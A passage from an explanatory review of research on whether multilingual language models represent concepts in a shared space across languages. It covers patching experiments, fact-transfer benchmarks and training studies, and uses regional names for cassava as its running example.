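score = −(sum of *p* log *p* over the five languages) / log 5

A feature scores 0 if it is active only in Arabic, 0.43 if it is equally active in two of the five languages and inactive in the other three, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

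In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, as the three-stage account predicts. The pattern appeared in every mixture and in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not show it, so the three stages may require more than four layers.

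This score doesn't measure meaning, so a feature for commas could score 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced which features the models used to complete sentences such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". They again found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers. Their own models were tiny, with at most about 178 million parameters, and five languages are a small sample.

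They also found a problem at the first stage, where the tokenizer often cut Arabic words into small fragments even though its training text was balanced. The layers up to layer 3 mainly put these fragments back together. A name like "macaxeira" could likewise enter the common space later or less reliably than "house" does.

### Models that each learned one language

All these models learned their languages together, with one set of parameters. An ICLR 2026 study, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, tests whether common structure also appears in models trained separately. It uses Goldfish, a family of small models covering 350 languages. Each model learned a single language, with its own text, vocabulary and parameters. The study finds that the models represent matching sentences in similar ways, especially when they have more training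 data or their languages are closely related. Copying hidden states from one model straight into another shifted the predictions towards the source meaning, most strongly in early and intermediate layers.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) also used Goldfish models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Across 36 language pairs, the average was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences to break the pairing. For individual words within the sentences, the averages were 0.38 and 0.03. When English was paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek or Amharic, matching sentences scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones, compared with 0.62 higher for English and French.

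Next they used several thousand translated sentences to look for a single rotation that would align one model's space with another's. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

Zhou and colleagues then used the rotation for patching. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and the German model a German prompt about a different country, then replaced the German model's hidden states at the country's name with rotated ones from the English model. This made the capital asked for in the English prompt more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the patch came from the German model itself and about 50% for random patches. The test is lenient because the capital only had to become more likely, not become the top answer. Across five target languages, the success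 rate ranged from 66% to 85%.

Patches without the rotation did worse than chance. This seems to conflict with the ICLR study, which reports meaningful effects from unrotated patches, although differences in layers or scoring might explain the discrepancy.

The monolingual results make the shared view more plausible. If text in different languages leads to similar arrangements of meaning, a model that learns many languages at once can more easily combine them. But the results also weaken some of the evidence for the shared view. Zhou and colleagues found high similarity between an English-only model and a German-only model, which have separate concepts by construction. A similarity score that ignores rotation therefore can't show that a multilingual model has one concept rather than two with similar relations to other concepts. Pierre could know that Londres and London are each a capital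 on a river and still think of them as two cities. The patches that Dumas and colleagues made needed no rotation, so they are better evidence of a common space.

### Whether the common space leans towards English

Supporters of the shared view disagree about whether the common space is neutral between languages or organised around English. The dispute began with the logit lens, a tool that turns a hidden state from an earlier layer into probabilities for the next token, using the step the model normally applies only to its final hidden state. Dumas and colleagues recount that Chris Wendler and others used it on simple multilingual tasks in 2024. The middle layers produced the English word first, even when neither the input nor the output was English, and the word in the target language appeared only in later layers.

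The model might be translating its input into English and processing it in English. Alternatively, its middle layers might be language-neutral but lie closer to English output words because its training data contained so much more English. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with the logit lens alone, since it only translates a hidden state into words the model could output.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models represent concepts in an English-centred space. They found that interventions on hidden states worked better when derived from English text, even if the output was in another language. If the space were universal, interventions derived from any language should have worked equally well. Their conclusion applies to words with substantial meaning, in models trained mainly on English. They did not find the same pattern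 for non-lexical words.

Qian and Scherrer also found an early role for English. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they used the hidden state from an unrelated sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the hidden state from a run with English output began to switch the output to English at around layers 15 and 16. Hidden states from unrelated sentences switched it just as well, so at this point the copied state carried information about the output language but not the content.

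Content took effect next, at layer 17. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used pairs in which both runs had the same output language. At that layer, the advantage of the right sentence over an unrelated one rose from 0.43 to 4.43 points on a 100-point translation score. Other output languages mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Qian and Scherrer interpret this as an English default that comes before content. But the good runs in the first test had English as their requested output, so the patches show that the model selects English earlier than it selects, say, Russian or Swedish. The patches alone don't show that it starts from English whatever language the user requests. In the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, Italian also took effect before the concept did, so English may not be the only language with an early signal. A model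 could also select its output language before the concept and still keep its concepts language-neutral.

Harrasse and colleagues trained one model without any English, and its middle layers were as multilingual as those of their other models. This is the strongest evidence against a necessary role for English. The other models did lean somewhat towards English, with the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rising from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased.

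The results also depend on the tool used. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied different tools to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave much more weight to English. Another tool, which learned where each language's hidden states tend to lie and matched each new state to the language it most resembled, favoured the languages of the task.

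When Bayazit and colleagues used the logit lens on translation between two non-English languages, English words stayed fairly likely in Llama 2, less likely in Aya 23, and least likely in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The researchers can't determine which tool is right because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found little sign that four families of multilingual models process other languages through English. In the two that generate text, BLOOM and mGPT, the hidden states for other languages grew more distant from the English ones approaching the middle layers, where processing through English should have brought them closer. This doesn't clearly support a neutral common space, though, because Basirat concludes that these models mostly keep languages in separate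 spaces. The study also looked at word classes such as nouns and verbs, not at meanings.

On balance, a common space doesn't need English, but it probably leans towards English in models that learned mostly from English text. The lean seems to vary with the training mixture, and the logit lens probably exaggerates it.

### Names without an English equivalent

A lean towards English may do little harm for "singkong", because English has a word for the same plant. *Macaxeira*, in its northern Brazilian sense of sweet cassava, has no single-word English equivalent. If a model's middle layers are organised around English words, the nearest one is "cassava", which also covers the bitter plant that northerners call *mandioca*. The model could then merge the two and lose a distinction that matters for cooking. Bella and colleagues criticised English-centred databases for the same reason.

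A neutral space could keep *macaxeira* and *mandioca* separate if the model was trained on enough text to learn the difference. An English-centred space might do so too, since English speakers can say "sweet cassava" and hidden states aren't limited to the meanings of single words. A bias towards English therefore makes it more likely, but not inevitable, that a model will wrongly merge such words.

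Few experiments have looked at such words. Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, as an example of a kind of concept they did not study. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) comes closer by looking at lexical gaps, which occur where a word in one language has no single-word translation in another. It notes that many of these words stand for culture-specific concepts that models fail to capture.

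Even so, its method could use the models' own numerical representations of words to distinguish Korean and English emotion words that lack a single-word translation from those that have one, and to estimate how large each gap was. If the models treated every such word exactly like its nearest translation, the method should have failed. The result is encouraging for names like *macaxeira*, but Korean and English both have plenty of text, and emotion words are a special case.

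### Common nouns and the reply from NLLB-200

The main objection to the shared view is that most of the tests use common words in languages that are well represented in training data. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, such as "book" and "ant". Anthropic's example was "small". Zhou and colleagues included Swahili and Amharic when measuring similarity but not when patching. If the graded view is right, a model should also share almost everything across languages for common words like these. The results are therefore evidence against fully separate concepts, but they don't distinguish between the shared and graded views, which differ over rarer words.

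Supporters can reply with evidence from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, many of them low-resource. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) tested a version with 600 million parameters on 101 concepts in 135 languages. The concepts came from the Swadesh list, linguists' list of basic meanings that most languages have words for, such as "water" and "night". Mathewson put each word into a translation of "I saw a {word} near the river" and took the hidden states for that word from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input.

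After a correction for directions shared by all the words, the average cosine similarity between two languages' words for the same concept was 0.58, ranging from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". Words for different concepts were on average 2.25 times as far apart as words for the same concept in different languages. When Mathewson subtracted each language's average hidden state, the ratio rose to 2.69, which suggests that part of the distance between translations reflects the language rather than the meaning.

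Similar spelling could not explain the result, since it accounted for only about 1% of the differences between concepts. For other vocabulary, though, similar spelling can be misleading. Modern words such as "telephone" and "democracy" scored higher than the core vocabulary, probably because many languages have borrowed the same word. Against ordinary concrete nouns that were not loanwords, the core vocabulary had no clear advantage, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.78 before the correction. This mildly supports the shared-concept view, because it suggests that the results extend beyond the Swadesh list.

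Using the same sentence every time may have affected the scores. When Mathewson repeated the test with single words and no sentence, the concepts ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.867), but their scores changed by 0.128 on average. A statistical test comparing the two versions gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸, which is strong evidence that the scores differ, although Mathewson interprets it as showing no significant difference. The ranking of concepts is therefore more reliable than the similarity scores.

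NLLB-200 also had an advantage over chat models because it learned from sentences paired with their translations, which directly rewards treating "water" and Swahili *maji* alike. Chat models learn mostly from text without such pairs. The averages over 135 languages don't show how well the model did on the smallest languages. In a related test of whether differences between concepts, such as fire and water, stay the same across languages, results varied more in some language families, including Swahili's family, Niger-Congo.

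Mathewson's study is thus a better answer to the objection about languages than to the one about words. *Macaxeira* is rare even in Portuguese, unlike "water" and "night", which are common even in languages whose available text is mostly biblical.

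## The case for separate concepts tied to each language

Models often answer a question correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. Supporters of separate concepts think this happens because a model links different facts to each language's concept. If a model held one concept of cassava for all languages, it could learn a fact about the plant from Indonesian text and state it in English.

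### Facts that stay in one language

To test this, researchers need facts that probably appeared in only one language in a model's training data. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) takes its facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 language editions. Google's model Gemini wrote questions and answers from the articles' opening sentences, and people checked these and their machine translations into the other 11 languages. A typical question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in German. The test has 384 questions in 12 languages, and models must answer from memory.

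The transfer score covers only facts that a model can state in the source language, meaning the language of the original article:

transfer score = answers correct in both the source language and another language / answers correct in the source language

In early 2025, GPT-4o had the highest score, 67.0%. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 20 later models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 78.0%, but more than a fifth of what it could state in the source language still did not carry over.

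Part of the shortfall comes from facts that a model recalls unreliably in any language. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Spanish. After a correct German answer, it still has only a 50% chance of getting the Spanish one right. Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked every question ten times in each language and estimated how a model's success rate in other languages compares with its rate in the source language. An adjusted score of 100 means that the two rates are equal.

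| Model | Transfer score (%) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.1 | 48.2 |

Unreliable knowledge explains much of GPT-OSS 120B's low transfer score but little of Claude Opus 4.7's. None of the 20 models had an adjusted score above 85.

Reasoning carries over between languages much better than facts do. On school maths problems, Gemini 3 Flash had an adjusted score of 99.6. Facts carry over better between languages that share a script. Averaged over all the models, the adjusted score on ECLeKTic, which tests facts, was 79.1 between languages that share a script and 61.7 between languages that don't. For maths, the scores were 89.6 and 89.1.

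Models can also use a text in one language to answer a question in another. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the source passage, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, likewise found that closed models such as GPT-5.5 generally used a fact from a document whatever the language of the question. When an English document contradicted one in another language, though, the answer tended to follow the document in the language of the question. The failures on ECLeKTic therefore seem to come from what models have stored, or from how they retrieve it.

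Some of the missing facts are in memory but hard to reach. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its transfer score to 70.0%. Adding the title of the source article raised it to 75.8%, though a title such as "Tobias Meister" can give the answer away. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better when it reasoned before answering, with an adjusted score of 81.7 instead of 60.4. These gains are consistent with a mild form of the separate-concepts view, in which a fact is tied to one language but a reminder can still help the model recall it in another. Similarly, Pierre would realize that his two cities are the same if someone told him that Londres is London.

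### Two invented languages

ECLeKTic can't explain why facts stay in one language, because nobody outside the companies that built the models knows exactly what was in the training data. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a Google DeepMind study, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They trained many models from scratch, most with only about 2 million parameters, on facts about where and when made-up people were born and died.

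The study used two artificial languages, each a set of sentence patterns made of random words, with gaps for the person and the city or year. "Luke Dunn was born in Edmonton" might become "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton". The two languages shared only the names of people and cities, and the years. Between 0% and 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

Blum and colleagues tested models on facts that had appeared in only one language in training. To test recall within that language, they used sentence patterns they had held back for each fact. To test recall across languages, they used the other language's patterns. The models recalled over 99% of facts within a language, but between 40% and 100% across languages, depending on the training data. One model recalled every year across languages but not every city.

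Blum and colleagues compared hidden states at different points in training to see why some models recalled facts across languages better than others. One model had seen 8% of the facts in both languages and ended up with poor recall across them. For a time early in training, its hidden states were similar mainly for sentences in the same language. A model that had seen 30% of the facts in both languages, and eventually recalled every fact across them, did not separate the languages this way.

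The language unification score turns this pattern into a number. For each fact, it divides the average similarity between sentences that state the fact in different languages by the average similarity between sentences that state it in the same language. A model's score is the average of these ratios:

unification score = average over facts of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language)

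Similarity here is the cosine similarity between hidden states at the word just before the answer, usually with the states from all layers joined into one vector. If sentences stating a fact have an average similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means switching languages changes the hidden state no more than rewording the sentence does.

The score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. A second version, which compares gradients (the changes each sentence would make to the model's parameters during training), had a correlation of 0.94. The score could be as useful as a small cross-language test for choosing the best of several trained models. However, an untrained model scores about 1, because it processes sentences in different languages no differently from sentences in the same language, so a high score is informative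 only if the model has also learned the facts.

This strong correlation could still have a common cause, since models trained on more facts in both languages had higher scores and better recall. Blum and colleagues therefore also changed the training data in ways that kept the number of shared facts constant.

### Why a model separates two languages

Blum and colleagues' explanation depends on the order in which a model learns things. Before it has learned any individual facts, a model can improve its predictions by learning which answers are common in each language. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so Madrid is a better prediction than Munich in a Spanish sentence. Blum and colleagues use "informativeness" for how well the language predicts the content, and "extractability" for how easy the language is to recognise. When both are high, the model learns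 to distinguish the languages before it learns the facts, and it then represents the facts separately for each language.

The test of informativeness started with data in which fewer than 10% of the facts appeared in both languages. By chance, some years and cities were more common in one language than in the other. Two larger datasets each added the same number of examples about the same new events. Suppose 1911 was the answer in 60 sentences of one language and 40 of the other. The balanced dataset adds 20 sentences with that answer to the second language, so both have 60. The imbalanced dataset adds 20 to the first, so the counts are 80 and 40.

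Recall across languages was consistently worst with the imbalanced data. Balancing the data improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages. Local subject matter can therefore make recall across languages worse even if the amount of translated text stays the same.

To test the effect of extractability, or how easily a model can tell which language it is reading, Blum and colleagues changed the tokenizer. The original made every word a token, so almost any token identified the language. The new one split text into single characters. With everything in lower case, both languages used the same characters, so a model had to read several of them before it could recognise the language. Recall across languages improved. Because a new tokenizer changes other things too, they also tested it with one language in lower case and the other in capitals. The characters then identified the language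 again, and recall was worse than with everything in lower case.

Real models show a similar pattern. Blum and colleagues tested four downloadable models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers were more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because languages that share tokens with English often spell names the same way. ECLeKTic's script effect has the same problem, because the name Tobias Meister keeps its spelling in French and Indonesian but not in Japanese.

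### What this suggests for regional names

This study did not test regional names, but they seem likely to be both informative and easy to recognise. Text that contains "macaxeira" is probably Brazilian and probably about the food or farming of the North or Northeast. "Singkong" is just as strong a sign that a text is about Indonesia. A model could predict the surrounding words better by treating each name as a sign of local content, long before it learns that both names refer to the same plant. If Blum and colleagues are right about the mechanism, this should favour separate concepts.

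How strongly training pushes a model to separate two names would depend on the pair. *Singkong* and *cassava* usually appear in text in different languages, whereas *macaxeira* and *mandioca* both appear in Portuguese, so only the subject matter and a few other local words distinguish their contexts. It might also depend on the fact being learned. Recipes vary by region, so a local name helps predict them. The plant contains cyanide everywhere, but a model could still associate the danger with one name if most of the warnings in its training data use that name.

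Blum and colleagues kept the names of people and cities the same in both languages and changed only the language around them, as if every language called the plant "cassava". The models often failed to connect facts even with this help. Different names could plausibly make the separation worse, but the study didn't test that.

### When the names differ too

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, varied the names as well. They added 2,048 made-up facts to the training text of bilingual models, for example that Arqous is a spice from celery stalks. In Arabic and Russian text they wrote each name in the local script, so its forms had no tokens in common. A model saw each fact about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then fitted a line to its accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

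accuracy in language A = constant + *a* × (times seen in A) + *b* × (times seen in B)

The ratio *b* / *a* compares the value of seeing a fact once in language B with that of seeing it once in A. It would be 100% if the model shared everything. An English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, averaged over both directions, so about 110 sentences in one language are worth one in the other. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%.

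English and Arabic also differ in grammar and in what people write about. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English by replacing each token with a new one. They then trained a model on both versions, which had the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. The score was −2.6%, which amounts to no sharing, and a 7-billion-parameter model did no better.

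The researchers also examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first assigns to its tokens. The two copies of English had similar arrangements that a simple transformation could largely line up, but matching tokens did not correspond. Zhou and colleagues found a similar resemblance between models that had each learned one language. Here it occurred inside a single model, which makes similar structure an even weaker sign of a shared concept.

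When Gaber and colleagues trained an English–Arabic model to give translated passages similar hidden states, its score still rose only to 2.5%. This complicates the unification score. Similar hidden states may be a good sign when they arise through ordinary training, but forcing them to be similar may not make facts carry over.

Sharing tokens worked far better. In the experiment with two copies of English, the score rose from 8.6% to 82.7% when twin tokens had to share half of their embeddings instead of a fifth. For real Arabic, the researchers replaced each word with an English dictionary translation but kept the Arabic word order, which raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, the score reached only 3.0%, so the meanings had to match as well as the tokens.

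The size of that improvement is uncertain. Accuracy levels off as a model sees a fact more often, and a curve that allows for this fits the data better than a straight line. With the curve, estimated sharing is only 0.15% before the change and 0.49% after it. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve doesn't give a reliable estimate of the ratio. Both methods estimate that sharing is close to zero in the ordinary English–Arabic model.

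These conditions were harsher than those chat models learn in. The two copies of English had nothing to link them, while the web has dictionaries, translations and pages that mix languages. Commercial models are also much larger, which may be why they do so much better on ECLeKTic, although their training data probably included some of its facts in several languages despite the missing Wikipedia articles. The experiments are strong evidence that training on two vocabularies does not automatically connect them. They don't show that a model will fail to connect "singkong" and "cassava" when its training data includes statements that they are the same plant.

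The evidence for separate concepts does not contradict the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues, which used common words such as "book". It mostly concerns particular people, companies and products, which appear far less often in a model's training data. A model could use one concept for a spice across languages and still have two unconnected concepts for Arqous.

### Traces of the word itself

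Even a model that connects two names may keep track of which one the user typed. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that reused many of the original's words but changed its meaning. At each layer they checked whether the original and the paraphrase were the closest pair. Often they were not, because shared words brought sentences with different meanings closer together. These errors became less common in deeper layers but did not disappear. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings made many errors when only a relation or an attribute, such as a colour, changed.

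Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then recovered somewhat before declining again near the output. The three-stage account predicts the dip in the middle. It also suggests that meaning should be clearest there, but in several of the study's tests, meaning was weak in those layers too.

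Shared wording can also affect stored facts. After the researchers edited a fact in a model's parameters, the model's top answer changed for 57% of questions about unrelated facts that were worded like the edited fact, and for 49% of those that were not.

This study did not compare languages. A trace of a word is also not a separate concept, since even a model with a single concept for all the plant's names needs some record of "macaxeira" to repeat the user's word in its reply. The results count mainly against a strict version of the shared-concept view, in which the middle layers contain only meaning.

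### Mistakes in the test sentences

Some failures of recall across languages come from flaws in the tests. MLAMA, a widely used test of factual knowledge in 53 languages, combines names and sentence patterns that were translated separately, so the sentences are often ungrammatical. In Russian, for example, a sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses a masculine verb. The Czech version uses the word for financial capital instead of the word for a capital city.

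In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) replaced these sentences with whole-sentence translations from Google Translate. They tested Llama 2 7B in nine languages, counting a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer above a set of wrong ones. The share of known facts rose from 54.7% to 78.6% in Indonesian, from 58.7% to 76.5% in Vietnamese and from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech. It stayed at 72.5% in Spanish and hardly changed in Croatian. Better grammar explains only part of the gains, because Google Translate also sometimes added helpful details, such as what kind of thing a name referred to.

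Tests built like MLAMA can therefore make languages look more separate than they are, and in some languages the effect is large. The results don't show how much of the gap with English would remain with better test sentences, because Semenov and Sennrich did not test English and the facts differed between languages.

The strongest evidence for separation does not rely on such sentences. ECLeKTic uses translations of whole questions, which people checked and corrected. The artificial languages in the DeepMind study had no grammar, so grammatical errors were impossible. In the experiment by Gaber and colleagues, the second copy of English was exactly as fluent as the first, yet facts the model learned in one copy did not help it in the other.

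## The case that sharing weakens as words get rarer

Supporters of the graded view agree that models have a common space of meanings, but they think a model ties words and languages to it more firmly when it has seen more text containing them. A model that has read "book" millions of times connects it to the same concept as its translations. A word it has read only a few dozen times may be connected to something vaguer, or to nothing useful. This would explain why patching experiments work well for common words, while facts about rarer things often don't carry over from one language to another.

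A word can be rare because its language is rare in training text, as Estonian is compared with Spanish, or because the thing it names is rare, as diodes are compared with animals. It can also be a rare name for a fairly common thing, as *macaxeira* is. Most experiments compare languages or things, so they provide only indirect evidence about regional names.

### One model at 26 points in its training

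The most detailed evidence comes from *When Meanings Meet*, in which Felicia Körner and colleagues followed EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, through its training. They tested it in 11 languages at 26 checkpoints, which are copies its developers saved during training.

| Languages | Share of EuroLLM's training text |
|---|---|
| English | 50%, falling to 32.5% in the last tenth of training |
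| Spanish, French | About 6% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 3–4% |
| Russian, Polish | 2–3% |
| Estonian, Finnish | About 1% |
| Cantonese, Swahili, Welsh | None |

The researchers used 398 nouns from Multi-SimLex, a word list with human translations, and adapted the patching method of Dumas and colleagues. Suppose EuroLLM is translating Estonian *seelik*, "skirt", into English. The researchers ran other prompts about a mill, such as one asking for the Polish translation of Spanish *molino*, and averaged the hidden states at the last token of each word for "mill". They then put this average into the Estonian prompt from layer 10 onwards. If EuroLLM wrote "mill", the average carried a concept the model could express in English, although none of the mill prompts contained English.

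They compared this mixed patch, which drew on up to 42 language pairs, with two other patches. One came from a prompt that only asked the model to copy an English word, and the other from a prompt in the same two languages as the target. The baseline was direct translation, in which EuroLLM translated the Estonian word for "mill". An answer usually had to match the expected word in full, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token.

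For most language pairs, the mixed patch did at least as well as direct translation throughout training, and Körner and colleagues conclude that the common space appears early. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, just over 1% of EuroLLM's training text. But many outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish, so matching direct translation there is weak evidence for a common space.

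The patch from English copying worked best at first when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, it did no better than the mixed patch and sometimes worse, which counts against a common space organised around English. The patch from the same two languages did no better than direct translation, and tended to do worse for languages with less text. Combining languages therefore seems to matter, as Dumas and colleagues also found.

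The strength of a language's tie to the common space depended largely on its share of the training text. Without patching, EuroLLM translated best between languages with plenty of training text and mostly failed with Swahili and Welsh. It did well with Cantonese despite having no Cantonese training text, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin. With the mixed patch, the input language mattered much less. Since the patch replaces the model's representation of the input word, much of the difficulty with languages the model handles poorly probably lies in connecting the word to the concept.

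Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. Three languages are too few to establish a trend. Russian was also at a disadvantage because it has many word endings, and the scoring counted a correct noun with the wrong ending as an error.

Translation improved in the last tenth of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues think this is because the developers switched from text translated mainly to or from English to text translated among many languages. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, from 9% to 34.4%, so the cause is uncertain.

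Two larger models gave similar results when the output was English. Apertus 8B, whose training text covers 1,811 languages, already had a common space at its first available checkpoint. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English collection that accidentally included some other languages. Its common space developed more gradually, and English patches generally worked better than mixed ones.

### Rare concepts

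Körner and colleagues ranked the expected English words by how common they are in English text. With the mixed patch, EuroLLM learned to produce the most common words early and seldom lost them. It got rarer words wrong more often and almost never produced some of them. Word frequency affected direct translation much less.

For French and Spanish, the mixed patch did worse than direct translation on the rarest concepts, as the graded view predicts. If a rare concept is only loosely tied to the shared space in Finnish, Polish and Chinese, its hidden states in those languages won't match closely, and their average will represent the concept poorly. The average should still work for a common concept.

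Spelling may explain part of this result. EuroLLM often copied French words into its English answers, and some of the rarer test words, such as "verdict", "diode" and "sonnet", are spelled the same in French. The model could have got these right by copying, even if it had little concept of what they meant, and the patch would have prevented this. Copying would explain why direct translation did well on rare words, but not why the mixed patch did badly.

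The test also measured only how common each English word is. It shows that a model shares less when a concept is rare, at least judging by its English name, but not what happens when a common concept has a rare name.

### Near misses and lost meanings

Native speakers sorted the wrong answers that EuroLLM gave with the mixed patch. They labelled all the English and Chinese answers, but only labelled the Russian answers for 111 of the 256 concept pairs.

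| Type of error | Expected word | EuroLLM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broader term | Liquor | Drink |
| Narrower term | Insect | Honeybee |
| Another member of the same category | Skirt | Dress |
| Related idea | Archer | Arrow |
| Unrelated | Aunt | Sheep |

Partly correct answers were more common than unrelated ones, and broader terms were more common than narrower ones. A word weakly linked to a concept may therefore give a model the general meaning but not the exact concept. Answers that named another member of the same category were also common, perhaps because language models learn which words can fill the same place in a sentence.

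These errors would have different consequences for cassava. A model that took *macaxeira* to mean only some root vegetable might give sensible but general cooking advice and leave out the cyanide warning. If it took the word to mean taro, it would wrongly merge two plants and might confidently give instructions for the wrong one.

The native speakers' labels also help explain why averaging across languages improves translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the mixed patch moved EuroLLM's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Most other languages have separate words for the two, so their average contained only the lawyer meaning. Similarly, the answer for Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from choosing between meanings, not from translating better. The same may be true of the improvement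 Dumas and colleagues reported.

Averaging hidden states across languages favours the meaning that most of the languages share, which is a drawback when studying regional names. If researchers averaged the hidden state for *mandioca*, used in the São Paulo sense of sweet cassava, with those for "cassava" and "singkong", they would probably lose the São Paulo sense and could wrongly conclude that the model had never learned it.

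### Whether separate concepts come first

Körner and colleagues found no sign that language-specific concepts appeared well before shared ones, but Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found that they did. On their account, a model first learns separate concepts for English "house", Spanish *casa* and German *Haus*, then merges them because its capacity is limited and one concept takes up less room than three.

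They studied two sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual model with public checkpoints, and a smaller model of their own. Instead of whole hidden states, they looked at individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they gave the model sentences that contained the concept and sentences that did not. They then picked the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished the two, repeated this in each language, and compared the results:

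overlap = neurons among the top 500 in both languages / 500

In the smaller BLOOM, the overlap grew during training to 83 of the 500 neurons, about one sixth. This is far more than chance would produce, since the model has tens of thousands of neurons. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The sentences in languages other than English came from a machine translation model, so mistranslations may have lowered the overlap for smaller languages.

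Riemenschneider and Frank also steered BLOOM by setting the "earthquake" neurons chosen from Spanish text to their typical activity for that concept and letting the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps, these neurons led mainly to Spanish output. After 400,000 steps, BLOOM still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. Neurons chosen from Swahili text never led it to write in Swahili.

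By late in training, then, the neurons no longer determined the language. But no prompt specified which language BLOOM should use, so it may have defaulted to a common one. The experiment does not show whether BLOOM could have expressed the same concepts in Swahili if prompted to.

Both accounts can be right. EuroLLM had been trained on 48 billion tokens before its first checkpoint, so a stage with separate concepts could already have ended by then. Blum and colleagues saw such a stage, briefly, in one of their small models. EuroLLM's training text also included translations from the start, which may have led it to form shared concepts sooner.

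The two methods also use different criteria for sharing. A patch works if it leads to the right word, even when the two languages rely on partly different neurons, but the overlap score counts only identical neurons. A model could therefore pass the patching test even if five sixths of its top neurons for a concept differed between languages.

Sharing a space can also change the concepts in it. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models that learned English together with different second languages, and reports that the second language affects where English concepts lie and can move the same concept in different directions. The differences were present at the first saved checkpoint and lasted through training.

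### Language family and word frequency in older models

In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) had already tried to find out which concepts line up best across languages. They took 4,397 noun concepts that dictionaries link across seven languages. For each of ten models, they used 3,000 of these to find a rotation that lined up another language's hidden states with the English ones, then tested how often the nearest English concept was the right one for the remaining words. The table gives the percentage correct for physical things, such as vehicles and lizards, in two of the models.

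| Language | Llama 2 13B | Aya 101 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 50.1 | 44.6 |
| Romanian | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| Basque | 14.1 | 18.4 |
| Finnish | 18.6 | 30.8 |
| Japanese | 23.4 | 26.7 |
| Thai | 1.9 | 29.1 |

French and Romanian, which belong to the same language family as English, did best. But language family doesn't fully explain the scores, because Thai scored 1.9% in one model and 29.1% in the other. Aya's developers trained it specifically for many languages, so the amount of Thai text probably accounts for much of the difference.

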